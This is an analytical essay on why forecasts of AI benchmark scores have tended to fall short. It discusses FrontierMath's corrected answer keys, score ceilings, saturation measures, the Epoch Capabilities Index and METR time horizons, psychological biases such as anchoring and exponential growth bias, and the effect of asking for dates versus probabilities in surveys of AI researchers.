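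By September 2026, the best score was 94%. That score and the earlier ones almost certainly come from different sets of problems, so it is weaker evidence for the logit line that starts from 2% than it appears. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 123 problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) were corrected and five were removed, leaving 295. Tier 4 is a smaller set of even harder problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank in much the same order on the new version but all score higher.

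If an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. Suppose, as an extreme case, that none of the 128 faulty problems in the main set could earn a point. The highest possible score would then have been 57%, and a model scoring 40.7% would have solved 71% of the sound problems. Dividing the old scores by 0.57 before taking logits gives forecasts for the corrected set:

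| Starting score | Line in logits, original scores | Line in logits, if no faulty problem could earn a point |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 81% | 97% |
| 18.7% | 67% | 93% |
| 24% | 60% | 89% |

On this assumption, the forecasts from every starting score are close to the actual result. The true effect was probably smaller, because a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a badly worded problem. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a May 2026 notice from Epoch AI, reported fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI expected most of them to be confirmed. If a third of the problems are out of reach, the forecasts range from 81% to 99%.

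The correction also makes the LEAP panel's FrontierMath forecasts look less bad. The median expert predicted a score of 55% by the end of 2027, not knowing that perfect mathematics might have scored only 57% to 67% on the uncorrected benchmark. Models did improve much faster than the experts expected, but part of the gap between 55% and 94% comes from repairs to the benchmark.

### Ceilings

A forecast should therefore allow for a ceiling below 100%, and sometimes for a floor above zero. On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, for example, a model that guesses every answer scores about 25%. If the floor is g and the ceiling is L, a forecaster can rescale each score before taking its logit:

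rescaled score = (s − g) / (L − g)

A benchmark's ceiling is hard to estimate in advance. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it thought 7% of the problems were faulty. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% and used 10% as a cautious estimate. All three figures were far below the 42% that the audit found.

Another way to look for a ceiling is to count the tasks that no model has solved. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) did this for the 290 private problems in the original main set. GPT-5 solved 29% in a single run. Over 32 runs, it solved 46% at least once, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 points for the first to 1.5 for the last. Epoch AI also picked ten problems that no model had solved and let GPT-5 try each of them 100 more times, but it solved none of them.

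Together, the models had solved 165 problems, or 57%, at least once across all the runs Epoch AI had on file. Extrapolating the shrinking gains suggested that the models current at the time would together solve at most 70%, however many times they tried. After allowing 10% for errors, Epoch AI concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for those models.

The audit suggests a different explanation, which is that many of the problems that looked too hard may have had wrong answers. 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, and the audit later found no error in the same share. The match must be partly coincidence, since some faulty problems were probably solvable and some sound ones were still unsolved. But if this explanation is right, models had already solved most of the sound problems at least once by October 2025, and much of the later rise came from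 solving them reliably.

The estimate also covered only the models available in October 2025. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected set. A count of unsolved tasks can suggest which gains are likely next, but a new model can solve tasks that no earlier model solved.

The survey's background notes gave a maximum score for each of RE-Bench's seven tasks, from 1.25 to 2.53, and Epoch AI averaged them to get an overall maximum of 1.82. Some respondents predicted a higher score, probably because they had not considered a maximum at all. The final result left out two of the tasks, so its maximum could have been anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two were omitted.

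### Assuming saturation too soon

Forecasters can also expect scores to reach the ceiling sooner than they do. In 2025, forecasters thought scores on SWE-bench Verified would level off at about 90%. o3 had scored 71.7%, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 88%, but the result was 80.9%. In support of high forecasts, some had argued that AI companies tuned their models for this benchmark, and others that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the S-curve.

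The S-curve argument was weaker than it sounds. A logistic curve is steepest at 50%, so at 72% it is already flattening, and with a ceiling of 90% it flattens even sooner. The forecast rise from 71.7% to 88% is a gain of 1.06 logits, and the actual gain was 0.51, so ability on these tasks would have had to grow about twice as fast as it did for the forecast to be right.

Separate analyses estimate that only 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty, which is too few to explain the shortfall. In Epoch AI's runs, the models together had solved 87% of the tasks at least once. The forecast of 88% therefore assumed that one model would solve slightly more tasks than all of them had combined.

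The forecasters' ceiling was also too low. *AI Benchmark Report* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 95% in June 2026. The share of tasks that the best model failed fell by only a third during 2025, from 28.3% to 19.1%, then by almost three-quarters in under six months. That score is at or above the limit implied by the estimated error rate, so either few tasks were faulty or models had learned to pass some of the faulty tests. The second is plausible because OpenAI has found that scores on this benchmark increasingly reflect whether a model saw the same code repositories in training. OpenAI also found that many of the tasks that models often fail have tests that reject working solutions.

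### Why records rise in jumps

The S-curve describes the gradual growth of ability, but forecasting questions are usually about the state of the art, which rises only when someone tests a better model. It can stay flat for months and then rise sharply in a day. For example, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31% in a single run. It solved 15 of the 48 problems, while all earlier models together had solved 13.

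In a forecast of the best score by a deadline, scores below the current record have zero probability. The record itself has a substantial probability, equal to the chance that no better result appears in time, and the remaining probability is on higher scores. To see how this distribution changes over time, suppose the record is 60%, better models arrive at random, one every three months on average, and each solves a third of the tasks that the previous record-holder failed.

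| Best score at the deadline | Chance with six months left | Chance with one month left |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no new record) | 14% | 72% |
| 73% | 27% | 24% |
| 82% | 27% | 4% |
| 88% or more | 32% | under 1% |

The median forecast is 82% with six months left and 60%, the current record, with one month left. Even with one month left, the chance of a rise of at least 13 points is more than one in four. A bell curve cannot represent the one-month forecast, because a curve centred at 60% would put half its probability on scores below the record, and the record cannot fall. Real releases are less random than these forecasts assume, because companies often release models in response to each other's launches, so a forecaster should also check which models are due.

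Such a forecast can change suddenly, as it did in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*. In February 2026, its prices implied a median year-end score of about 64% and a 13% chance of 80% or more. By May, the median had risen to about 68%, and the chance of 80% or more to 16%. On 12 June, Epoch AI released the corrected problems and reported that Claude Fable 5 had solved 88% of those in Tier 4. Under the market's rules, an updated set of comparable difficulty replaces the old one. If the new set qualifies, nearly all the outcomes that traders had considered likely became impossible that day.

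### How quickly do benchmarks saturate?

The best score on MATH rose from 6.9% in 2021 to 94.8% by the start of 2025. The best score on FrontierMath rose by a similar amount in 22 months, partly because of corrections to the benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text-based benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly.

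They measured saturation by comparing the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the expected random error in the difference between the two scores. When chance could explain the gap among the top five models, R is near zero and the index is near 1. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

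The count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated the random error. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so 400 questions count as 20. If the best model scores 90% on such a benchmark and the fifth-best scores 87%, the index is 0.92, which is very high. With all 400 questions counted, it would be 0.17, which is low. When they tested this choice, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five bands. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate first than about how many have saturated.

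The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If five models score between 0.5% and 2% on 290 very hard problems, the index is 0.86, although the scores are far below the benchmark's ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and accept that they often can't distinguish it from true saturation with their data. The difference matters to forecasters because a saturated benchmark leaves almost no room for higher scores, while a stagnant one like this leaves nearly the whole range.

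Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant. The study may understate the effect of age because it required up-to-date results, which people are less likely to collect for a benchmark that models solved long ago. Still, the figure for new benchmarks suggests that forecasters should not count on a popular benchmark staying useful for more than two years.

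Keeping the test questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Among benchmarks of a similar age, those with more questions and those written by experts were less saturated.

### When there is no trend to extend

A benchmark score near zero gives almost no information about how far models have to go. A model just short of solving the benchmark's first tasks and one years away from solving them will both score about 0%. Ho and colleagues note that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

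ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, is an extreme case. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also reported a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

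Even a forecaster who thought in logits and expected very fast progress would have missed this. On the original scores, FrontierMath gained 3.52 logits in 2025, or 2.34 in eight months at that rate. That gain would raise a starting score of 1% to about 10% by November, but a starting score of 0.1% to only about 1%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the starting score, and "under 1%" is consistent with either.

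In such cases a forecaster has to rely on other evidence, such as how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks once models began to score above zero. The forecast should also be very wide, with meaningful probability both on a score still near zero and on one above 50%.

### Measures that outlast a single benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks to avoid the flat parts of the curve. It fits the logistic formula given earlier to all the known scores at once to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' results connect those tests. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

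The units are arbitrary: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty to show how much a point changes a model's score. The tasks in ARC-AGI, an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3, are similar to one another in difficulty, and the slope is 0.21, so a gain of about 13 points raises a model's score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, the same rise takes about 35 points.

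Although the method doesn't use dates, the best models' capability rose in a nearly straight line over time. This makes the index easier to extrapolate than a percentage score. In January 2026, when Cotra made the forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, the record was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year. At that pace it would have been about 164 by mid-September. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives the actual record as 166, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI sometimes revises the scale, so the two records may not be exactly comparable, but the straight-line extrapolation was close in a year when most forecasts for single benchmarks were too low.

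Translating the index back into a benchmark score worked less well. Cotra calculated that an index of 169 would correspond to about 85% on FrontierMath. The best score had reached 94% by September, when the index was still at 166. The corrected problems explain some of the gap, and specialisation probably explains some too, because a single index hides differences in a model's ability between subjects. On versions of the index limited to one field, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering.

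Ho and colleagues also found that capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at 0.69 of their original units a year instead of 0.35. Someone extending the trend has to decide how much of the earlier, slower period to include. The change might not be real, since their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, but METR's time horizons also began growing faster at about the same time. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that the size of each step on the index depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ, so a steady rise in the index need not mean that "true" ability is growing steadily.

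METR's time horizon has more natural units. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures on tasks of known length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and β is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon follows from the same curve:

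80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If β is 0.6 (an invented value), a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of one hour, so forecasters need to check which horizon a question uses.

The formula uses the logarithm of time, so steady progress appears as a constant doubling time, and the horizon has no upper limit. The horizon also agrees fairly well with the capabilities index. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. In their fit, average capability growth of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every four months.

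Both measures need hard tasks. Epoch AI includes a model in the capabilities index only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90% after the scores are adjusted to a common scale. As benchmarks saturate, fewer of them produce scores in that range. For the time horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the best models to fail, and these are slow to make. Timing one expert on a single 24-hour task takes three working days. New tasks may also differ in kind from the old ones, which could cause a break in the trend.

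Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that designers of new reasoning benchmarks will have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who do better than the models. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI announced in September, lacks the last of these. It has 68 significant mathematical problems that were unsolved as of August 2026, and a model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Forecasters have no earlier scores on it to extend, and no human result to indicate how many of the problems are feasible to solve.

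## Why do forecasts of rapid progress tend to come out too low?

Most explanations for low forecasts involve a mistake in reasoning, such as staying too close to the current score. Some of these mistakes should affect forecasts of anything that grows quickly, while others should affect only forecasts of benchmarks. One way to tell them apart is to compare a crowd's forecasts of benchmark scores with its forecasts of other measures of AI progress, which a Metaculus tournament makes possible.

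### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned the tournament in 2019. It offered prize money and had 111 questions, with horizons of six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, compared these answers with Metaculus's combined forecast when each question closed.

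| Kind of question | Example | Forecasts compared with results |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine learning benchmark | Too little progress |
| Computing power | Performance per dollar of the best AI chips | Too much progress |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Too much progress |
| Economic indicators | Market value of certain technology companies | Slightly too much, possibly by chance |

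Prieto found no evidence of bias across all 69 questions, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out and partly because the test was not very sensitive. With 69 outcomes, it detects a problem only if the share of outcomes below some percentile is wrong by about 16 percentage points. The gap between benchmarks and the other categories is clearer, and was statistically significant for computing power and publications in both of Prieto's tests and for economic indicators in one.

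Prieto gives several reasons to doubt the natural reading that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do little AI training. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference dates than on the field's growth. Most of the forecasts came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Nobody else had thoroughly checked the analysis.

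Even so, the results are hard to explain by a general failure to appreciate growth. Computing power and the number of AI papers had both been growing by a large percentage each year, so such a failure should have made forecasts of them too low as well, but those forecasts were too high.

### Staying too close to the current score

Anchoring means starting from a known number and adjusting it too little. If forecasters anchor on the current score, their predicted gains should be too small on nearly every benchmark.

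Hypermind's second MMLU forecast was well below the recent trend. In July 2022, its crowd expected the record to rise from 67.5% to only 72.5% in a year. According to Planned Obsolescence, GPT-3 scored 44% when the benchmark came out in September 2020, so the record had risen by more than 23 points in 18 months when Chinchilla reached 67.5%. At that pace, it would have reached about 87% by June 2023. The actual result was 86.4%.

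LEAP's experts also predicted much slower progress than the recent pace implied. FrontierMath scores rose from 1% to 29% between June 2024 and August 2025. At that rate, they would pass 80% before the end of 2027, but the median expert predicted 55%. Anchoring could explain this, but so could a deliberate judgement that the remaining problems would be much harder.

Anchoring explains the forecasts for 2025 less well. On AI Digest's five benchmarks, the median respondent's predicted gain averaged 90% of the actual gain, and on SWE-bench Verified it exceeded the actual gain. Anchoring should also have lowered the computing forecasts in the Metaculus tournament.

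Several other misses that look like anchoring may instead come from old data. The surveys gave out-of-date starting figures for Cybench, AI company revenue and METR's time horizon. A forecaster who applied the right growth rate to those figures would still have forecast too low. An experiment could separate the two causes by showing randomly assigned groups different dated scores from the same trend, such as the latest record or the one before it. People who adjust properly would make the same forecast from either score.

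### Underestimating exponential growth

Psychologists have studied a related mistake since the 1970s. In a typical task, people see an index with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years and have to guess its value five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is 22,026. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar describe people's answers as if they multiplied the last value each year by

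α e^(βb)

Here b is the true growth exponent, β is the share of it that people take into account, and α is a general willingness to name large numbers. For an accurate person, both α and β are 1. Earlier experiments found β to be about 0.20 for tables of numbers and 0.04 for graphs. If α is 1, a β of 0.20 gives an answer of about 400 instead of 22,026.

Timmers and Wagenaar found that people extend falling series much better than rising ones, and the best quarter of their students got the falling series right. More data makes people do worse on rising series. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curve. The students who saw seven points gave answers about a third as large as those who saw three. They had predicted this, because they thought people judge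 growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as more points fill the gaps. If the same is true of benchmarks, a long run of small records will look slower than a few large ones, even when the total growth is the same.

The size of the error also depends on how the question describes the growth. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, told 459 Swiss university students that a country had 974 cases of a disease. They described the same growth in two ways and asked either how many cases there would be after 30 days or how long the country would take to reach a million cases. The students answered without calculators.

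| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases in 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases in 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

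The median answer of 15,000 would be correct if cases grew by 9.5% a day instead of 26%. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele report that 83% of the students who saw the first version of the question thought most other participants would answer too low. AI experts may make the same mistake, since *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that it also occurs among people with advanced mathematical education.

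People misjudge growth that has already happened, too. In a study from March 2020, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%.

How much people underestimate exponential growth depends partly on the chart's axis. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers graphs of an outbreak's first 20 days and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Underestimation was worst on an ordinary axis that ran to 10,000 cases, ten times the range the data needed. On a logarithmic axis, which turns exponential growth into a nearly straight line, the estimates were much closer and the range made no difference.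 This fits the finding of Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, that people extend straight lines precisely and with little bias. Charts of new, very hard benchmarks usually have the same fault as the 10,000-case graphs, because their axis runs to 100% and a rise from 1% to 4% barely shows.

### Reasoning in percentage points

People who think in percentage points, as Todd did in his early forecasts, are likely to predict too little progress near the bottom of the S-curve and too much near the top. The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified fit this pattern. They were too high, and that benchmark had the highest starting score in AI Digest's survey.

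But the MMLU and FrontierMath forecasts described above were lower than even a straight-line trend in percentage points would have given. Those forecasters were not extending the trend at all, so misjudging the shape of the curve does not explain why their forecasts were too low.

OpenAI announced o3 in the middle of AI Digest's survey, which allows another rough test. Before the announcement, the best FrontierMath score was 2% and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 11%, a gain of 9 points. Afterwards, the best score was 24% and the median forecast was about 51%, a gain of 27 points. Forecasters who add a fixed number of points would have predicted similar gains both times. In logits, the predicted gains were much closer, at 1.8 and 1.2. Different people answered before and after, and a big jump is itself a reason to expect faster progress, but the results still suggest that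 many respondents did not treat all percentage points as equal.

One result from LEAP is also some evidence against exponential growth bias as the explanation. Schonger and Sele's students were more accurate when they had to say when growth would reach a threshold. LEAP's panelists, however, implied much slower progress when they had to say when METR's time horizon would reach eight hours than when they predicted how long it would be at the end of 2026.

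### Averaging a fast trend with a slow one

In early 2025, forecasters could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd writes that many of his forecasts ended up about halfway between the fast trend and the older, slow one. Progress stayed on the fast trend, so the forecasts were too low. He also underestimated the chance that progress would speed up again. He thinks that he had corrected this mistake and the one about percentage points by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

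Ho and colleagues estimate that capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. A forecaster who expects the average, 0.52, will predict about 75% of the progress that occurs if the fast trend continues. That is close to what AI Digest's respondents predicted for OSWorld, though they did better than that on three of the other four benchmarks. This explanation falls far short of accounting for LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath, and it cannot account for the misses on MATH and MMLU in 2022, because the faster trend had not yet begun.

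Averaging the fast and slow trends was reasonable. If they are equally likely, the halfway point is a good single guess, though it will be too high if the slow trend returns. A wide distribution that includes both would be a better forecast.

Sometimes there is no fast trend to include in the average. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of ARC-AGI, on which GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Many people concluded that real progress would take years, but o3 scored above 75% before the end of 2024.

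### Mistaking what is hard for people for what is hard for machines

People who judge a benchmark by how hard they would find it will probably underestimate progress on competition mathematics and overestimate it on tasks any child can do. There is some evidence of both errors. Respondents to AI Digest's survey cited the difficulty of Cybench's hacking tasks, and their forecasts were much too low. In Hypermind's first round, the only forecast that was too high was for adversarial CIFAR-10, a set of altered pictures that people still recognise easily.

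The most striking underestimate was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

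Results from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, are more mixed. The AI experts surveyed in 2016 were reasonably well calibrated overall, but Planned Obsolescence reports that they expected too much progress in robotics and games and too little in language, including programming. Robotics fits the explanation, since walking and handling objects come easily to people. Games fit less well, because people admire the leading players of many games for their skill.

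Experiments on how people think about AI also give mixed evidence. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people project their own choices onto AI about as strongly as onto other people, although they predict the AI's choices less accurately. This supports the idea that people use themselves as a guide to machines. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they are not. Someone who thinks this way might see a model fail at a simple task and doubt that it could do advanced mathematics. But the participants also overestimated the AI's performance relative to their own, which would make forecasts too high. Both experiments tested beliefs about existing systems, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

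### Leaving out methods not yet invented

A forecaster who lists the known ways to improve a model will miss any that researchers have yet to find. Lifland thought he had made this mistake with language models after GPT-3. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that large gains on MATH would need new algorithms, but a reader could easily conclude from this that progress would be slow instead of expecting new algorithms.

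This mistake should matter more in longer-range forecasts. Suppose important new methods arrive at random, once every two years on average. The chance of at least one arriving is 39% within a year and 86% within four years. LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts fit this pattern, since the one for the end of 2025 was mildly too low and those for 2027 and 2030 were much worse. In the Metaculus tournament, however, Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead did worse than those less than a year ahead.

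The mistake should also not affect people who extend a long trend in scores, because the trend already includes the effect of past inventions. Their forecasts will be too low only if new methods start to arrive faster or matter more than before.

Forecasters can also expect too much from a method once they know about it. In 2025, many people in the AI industry hoped that training models to reason about mathematics and code, whose answers a program can check, would also make them better at messier tasks. Earlier training in following instructions had carried over to almost everything users asked for. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes how this hope faded during the year, as reasoning models improved greatly in mathematics, logic and coding but much less elsewhere. Epoch AI's analyst similarly expected too much progress on FrontierMath after o3.

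### A habit of expecting little change

Superforecasters made their reputation on geopolitical questions, where dramatic change is usually unlikely before the question closes, so it helps to start by assuming that things will stay as they are. The same assumption would make forecasts of AI progress too low. It would also explain why the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse than experts on AI but better on climate technology, where both groups expected too much change.

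The tournament's forecasts of training costs suggest that this kind of caution may spread. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Readers who discussed the tournament's report on Planned Obsolescence's article pointed out that the experts had started much higher and lowered their forecast after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. One reader suspected groupthink among superforecasters, but the experts may simply have found the superforecasters' arguments convincing. The change moved the experts' forecast further from that of Cotra, who thought in 2023 that a single run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

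Groups without this background have made the same error. Members of the public in LEAP predicted less progress on FrontierMath than the superforecasters did, and the open crowds on Hypermind and Metaculus underestimated benchmark scores. A habit learned from geopolitics could make superforecasters' forecasts lower than experts', but it can't be the main reason so many people forecast too low.

### Intervals that are too narrow

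Narrow intervals make an ordinary miss look like a shock. But they should produce shocks in both directions, so they cannot explain why the median was too low.

The Metaculus tournament provides good evidence that forecast intervals were too narrow on the low side. For a calibrated forecaster, one in five of the results below the median should also be below the 10th percentile. Prieto found that when Metaculus expected too much progress, the result was below the 10th percentile more than half the time. Prieto also looked at the biggest misses in both directions and did not think that unlucky timing, such as a record-breaking paper on the last day, explained them.

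About 81% of the 80% intervals that AI Digest's respondents gave for benchmarks in 2025 contained the result, so forecasters in this field do not always make their intervals too narrow. They may still do so when forecasting more than a year ahead.

### Is there a general bias at all?

Perhaps forecasters have no lasting bias, and a few large surprises explain most of the misses. Better language models raised scores on many benchmarks in 2022, and reasoning models did the same from late 2024. When progress speeds up, even a forecaster who extends past trends perfectly will predict scores that are too low on almost every benchmark.

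Older forecasts support this reading. Metaculus ran another set of AI questions in late 2019 and early 2020, and Prieto found no bias in the 34 that had resolved. Prieto also cites an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, done in July 2021, a year before Minerva. It found only weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress.

Since then, forecasts have been too low in three years and close in two. Forecasts for 2022 were much too low. Steinhardt and Metaculus were close for 2023, superforecasters were too low for 2024, AI Digest's respondents were close for 2025, and LEAP's panelists have been too low on FrontierMath in 2026. If misses were equally likely in either direction, all three would be too low one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence of a bias.

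The choice of benchmarks may also exaggerate the pattern. AI companies work hard to improve on the benchmarks that customers and journalists follow, so scores on these should rise faster than on a typical benchmark. Organisers of forecasting contests tend to choose the same ones. Nobody works in the same way to raise the number of papers or the total power of the world's supercomputers, which could be why Metaculus forecasters underestimated only the benchmarks.

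SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are both problems for this argument. Some forecasters believed that companies were tuning their models for SWE-bench Verified, and the forecasts were too high, perhaps because forecasters had allowed for the tuning. For Cybench, many respondents expected companies to hide their results, and the forecasts were too low.

A second kind of selection happens when people retell the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* and Planned Obsolescence both describe Steinhardt's contest as if it covered only MATH and MMLU, which leaves out the two benchmarks on which the crowd was nearly right or too optimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also says that forecasters underestimated progress again in 2023, although Steinhardt and Metaculus both set their MATH medians slightly too high.

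### Where the pattern stops

Forecasts have often been too high for things other than benchmark scores, such as robotics in the 2016 survey and public concern about AI in 2025. But forecasts of AI companies' revenue were far too low in 2025, so the errors don't fit a simple pattern of underestimating AI's abilities and overestimating its effects on the world.

Some forecasts of fast progress have been about right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* recalls that people who extend trend lines had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI had therefore roughly caught up with the professionals but had not clearly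 overtaken them.

The outcome depended on which trend people extended. In the same series of contests, the AI team's deficit had grown from 8.9 points at the end of 2024 to 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, so someone who extended that trend would have expected AI to fall further behind. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says this was probably true at the time, but that AI is now close to human performance. He had doubted language models partly because they did not seem good at producing new insights, and he changed his mind once they began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

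### What would separate bias from bad luck?

A year of slow progress would be the most useful test of whether forecasters have a general bias toward low forecasts or were only surprised by acceleration. If they have a general bias, their forecasts should be about right in a slow year and too low even when progress continues at its usual pace. If they were only surprised by acceleration, their forecasts should be too high in a slow year.

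Organisers could test the selection argument by drawing benchmarks at random from all those published in a given year, including ones that companies seem to ignore. They would collect forecasts for every benchmark, pay for the tests themselves and report every result. If selection is the cause, forecasts should be too low only for the popular benchmarks, whereas a general bias would make them too low for the neglected ones as well.

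Collecting enough results of the current kind to detect bias would take a long time. If bias puts 75% of results above forecasters' medians instead of 50%, an evaluator would need about 23 independent results for an 80% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If results from the same year have a correlation of 0.5, they count as at most two independent results, so the test would take about 12 years. Comparing popular and neglected benchmarks within the same year could give an answer sooner, because a surprise that raised scores on both would largely cancel out.

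## Does asking for a date give a different answer from asking for a probability?

The form of the question may cause some of what looks like forecaster bias. In surveys of AI researchers, people asked to name a year expect human-level AI about twice as soon as people asked to give probabilities for set years.

A fixed-date question sets the date and asks for a score or a probability, such as the chance that AI will reach a milestone within 20 years. A fixed-threshold question sets the achievement and asks when it will happen, such as how many years it will take until there is a 50% chance that AI has reached the milestone. The survey terms for these two versions are "fixed-years" and "fixed-probabilities".

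Both versions concern the same curve, F(t), which is the probability that AI reaches the milestone by time t. Forecasters estimate either the probability for a given time or the time at which the curve reaches a given probability. A coherent forecaster who gives a 50% chance within 20 years would also answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

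AI Impacts has compared the two question forms since 2016 in a survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The survey had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts ran it again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the analysis covers 1,580 people.

Half of the respondents, chosen at random, give probabilities and the other half give years. Each person gets the same form of question throughout, to reduce confusion, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold much the same beliefs, so any large difference between their answers comes from how the question is asked.

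In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), some people estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others estimated the chance that it would happen within three set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For 39 narrow tasks, people forecast when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

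*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in 2019, asked when AI would reach milestones and the results would be public, which can be later than when the milestones become feasible. Its fixed-years form also used much nearer dates, one, five and ten years away.

### How large is the gap?

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the main question, which was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Those who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues give the two forms equal weight, which produces their published date of 2047.

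These figures come from fitted curves, but the gap is just as large in the raw answers (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The last column is for a similar question about when machines could do every human occupation.
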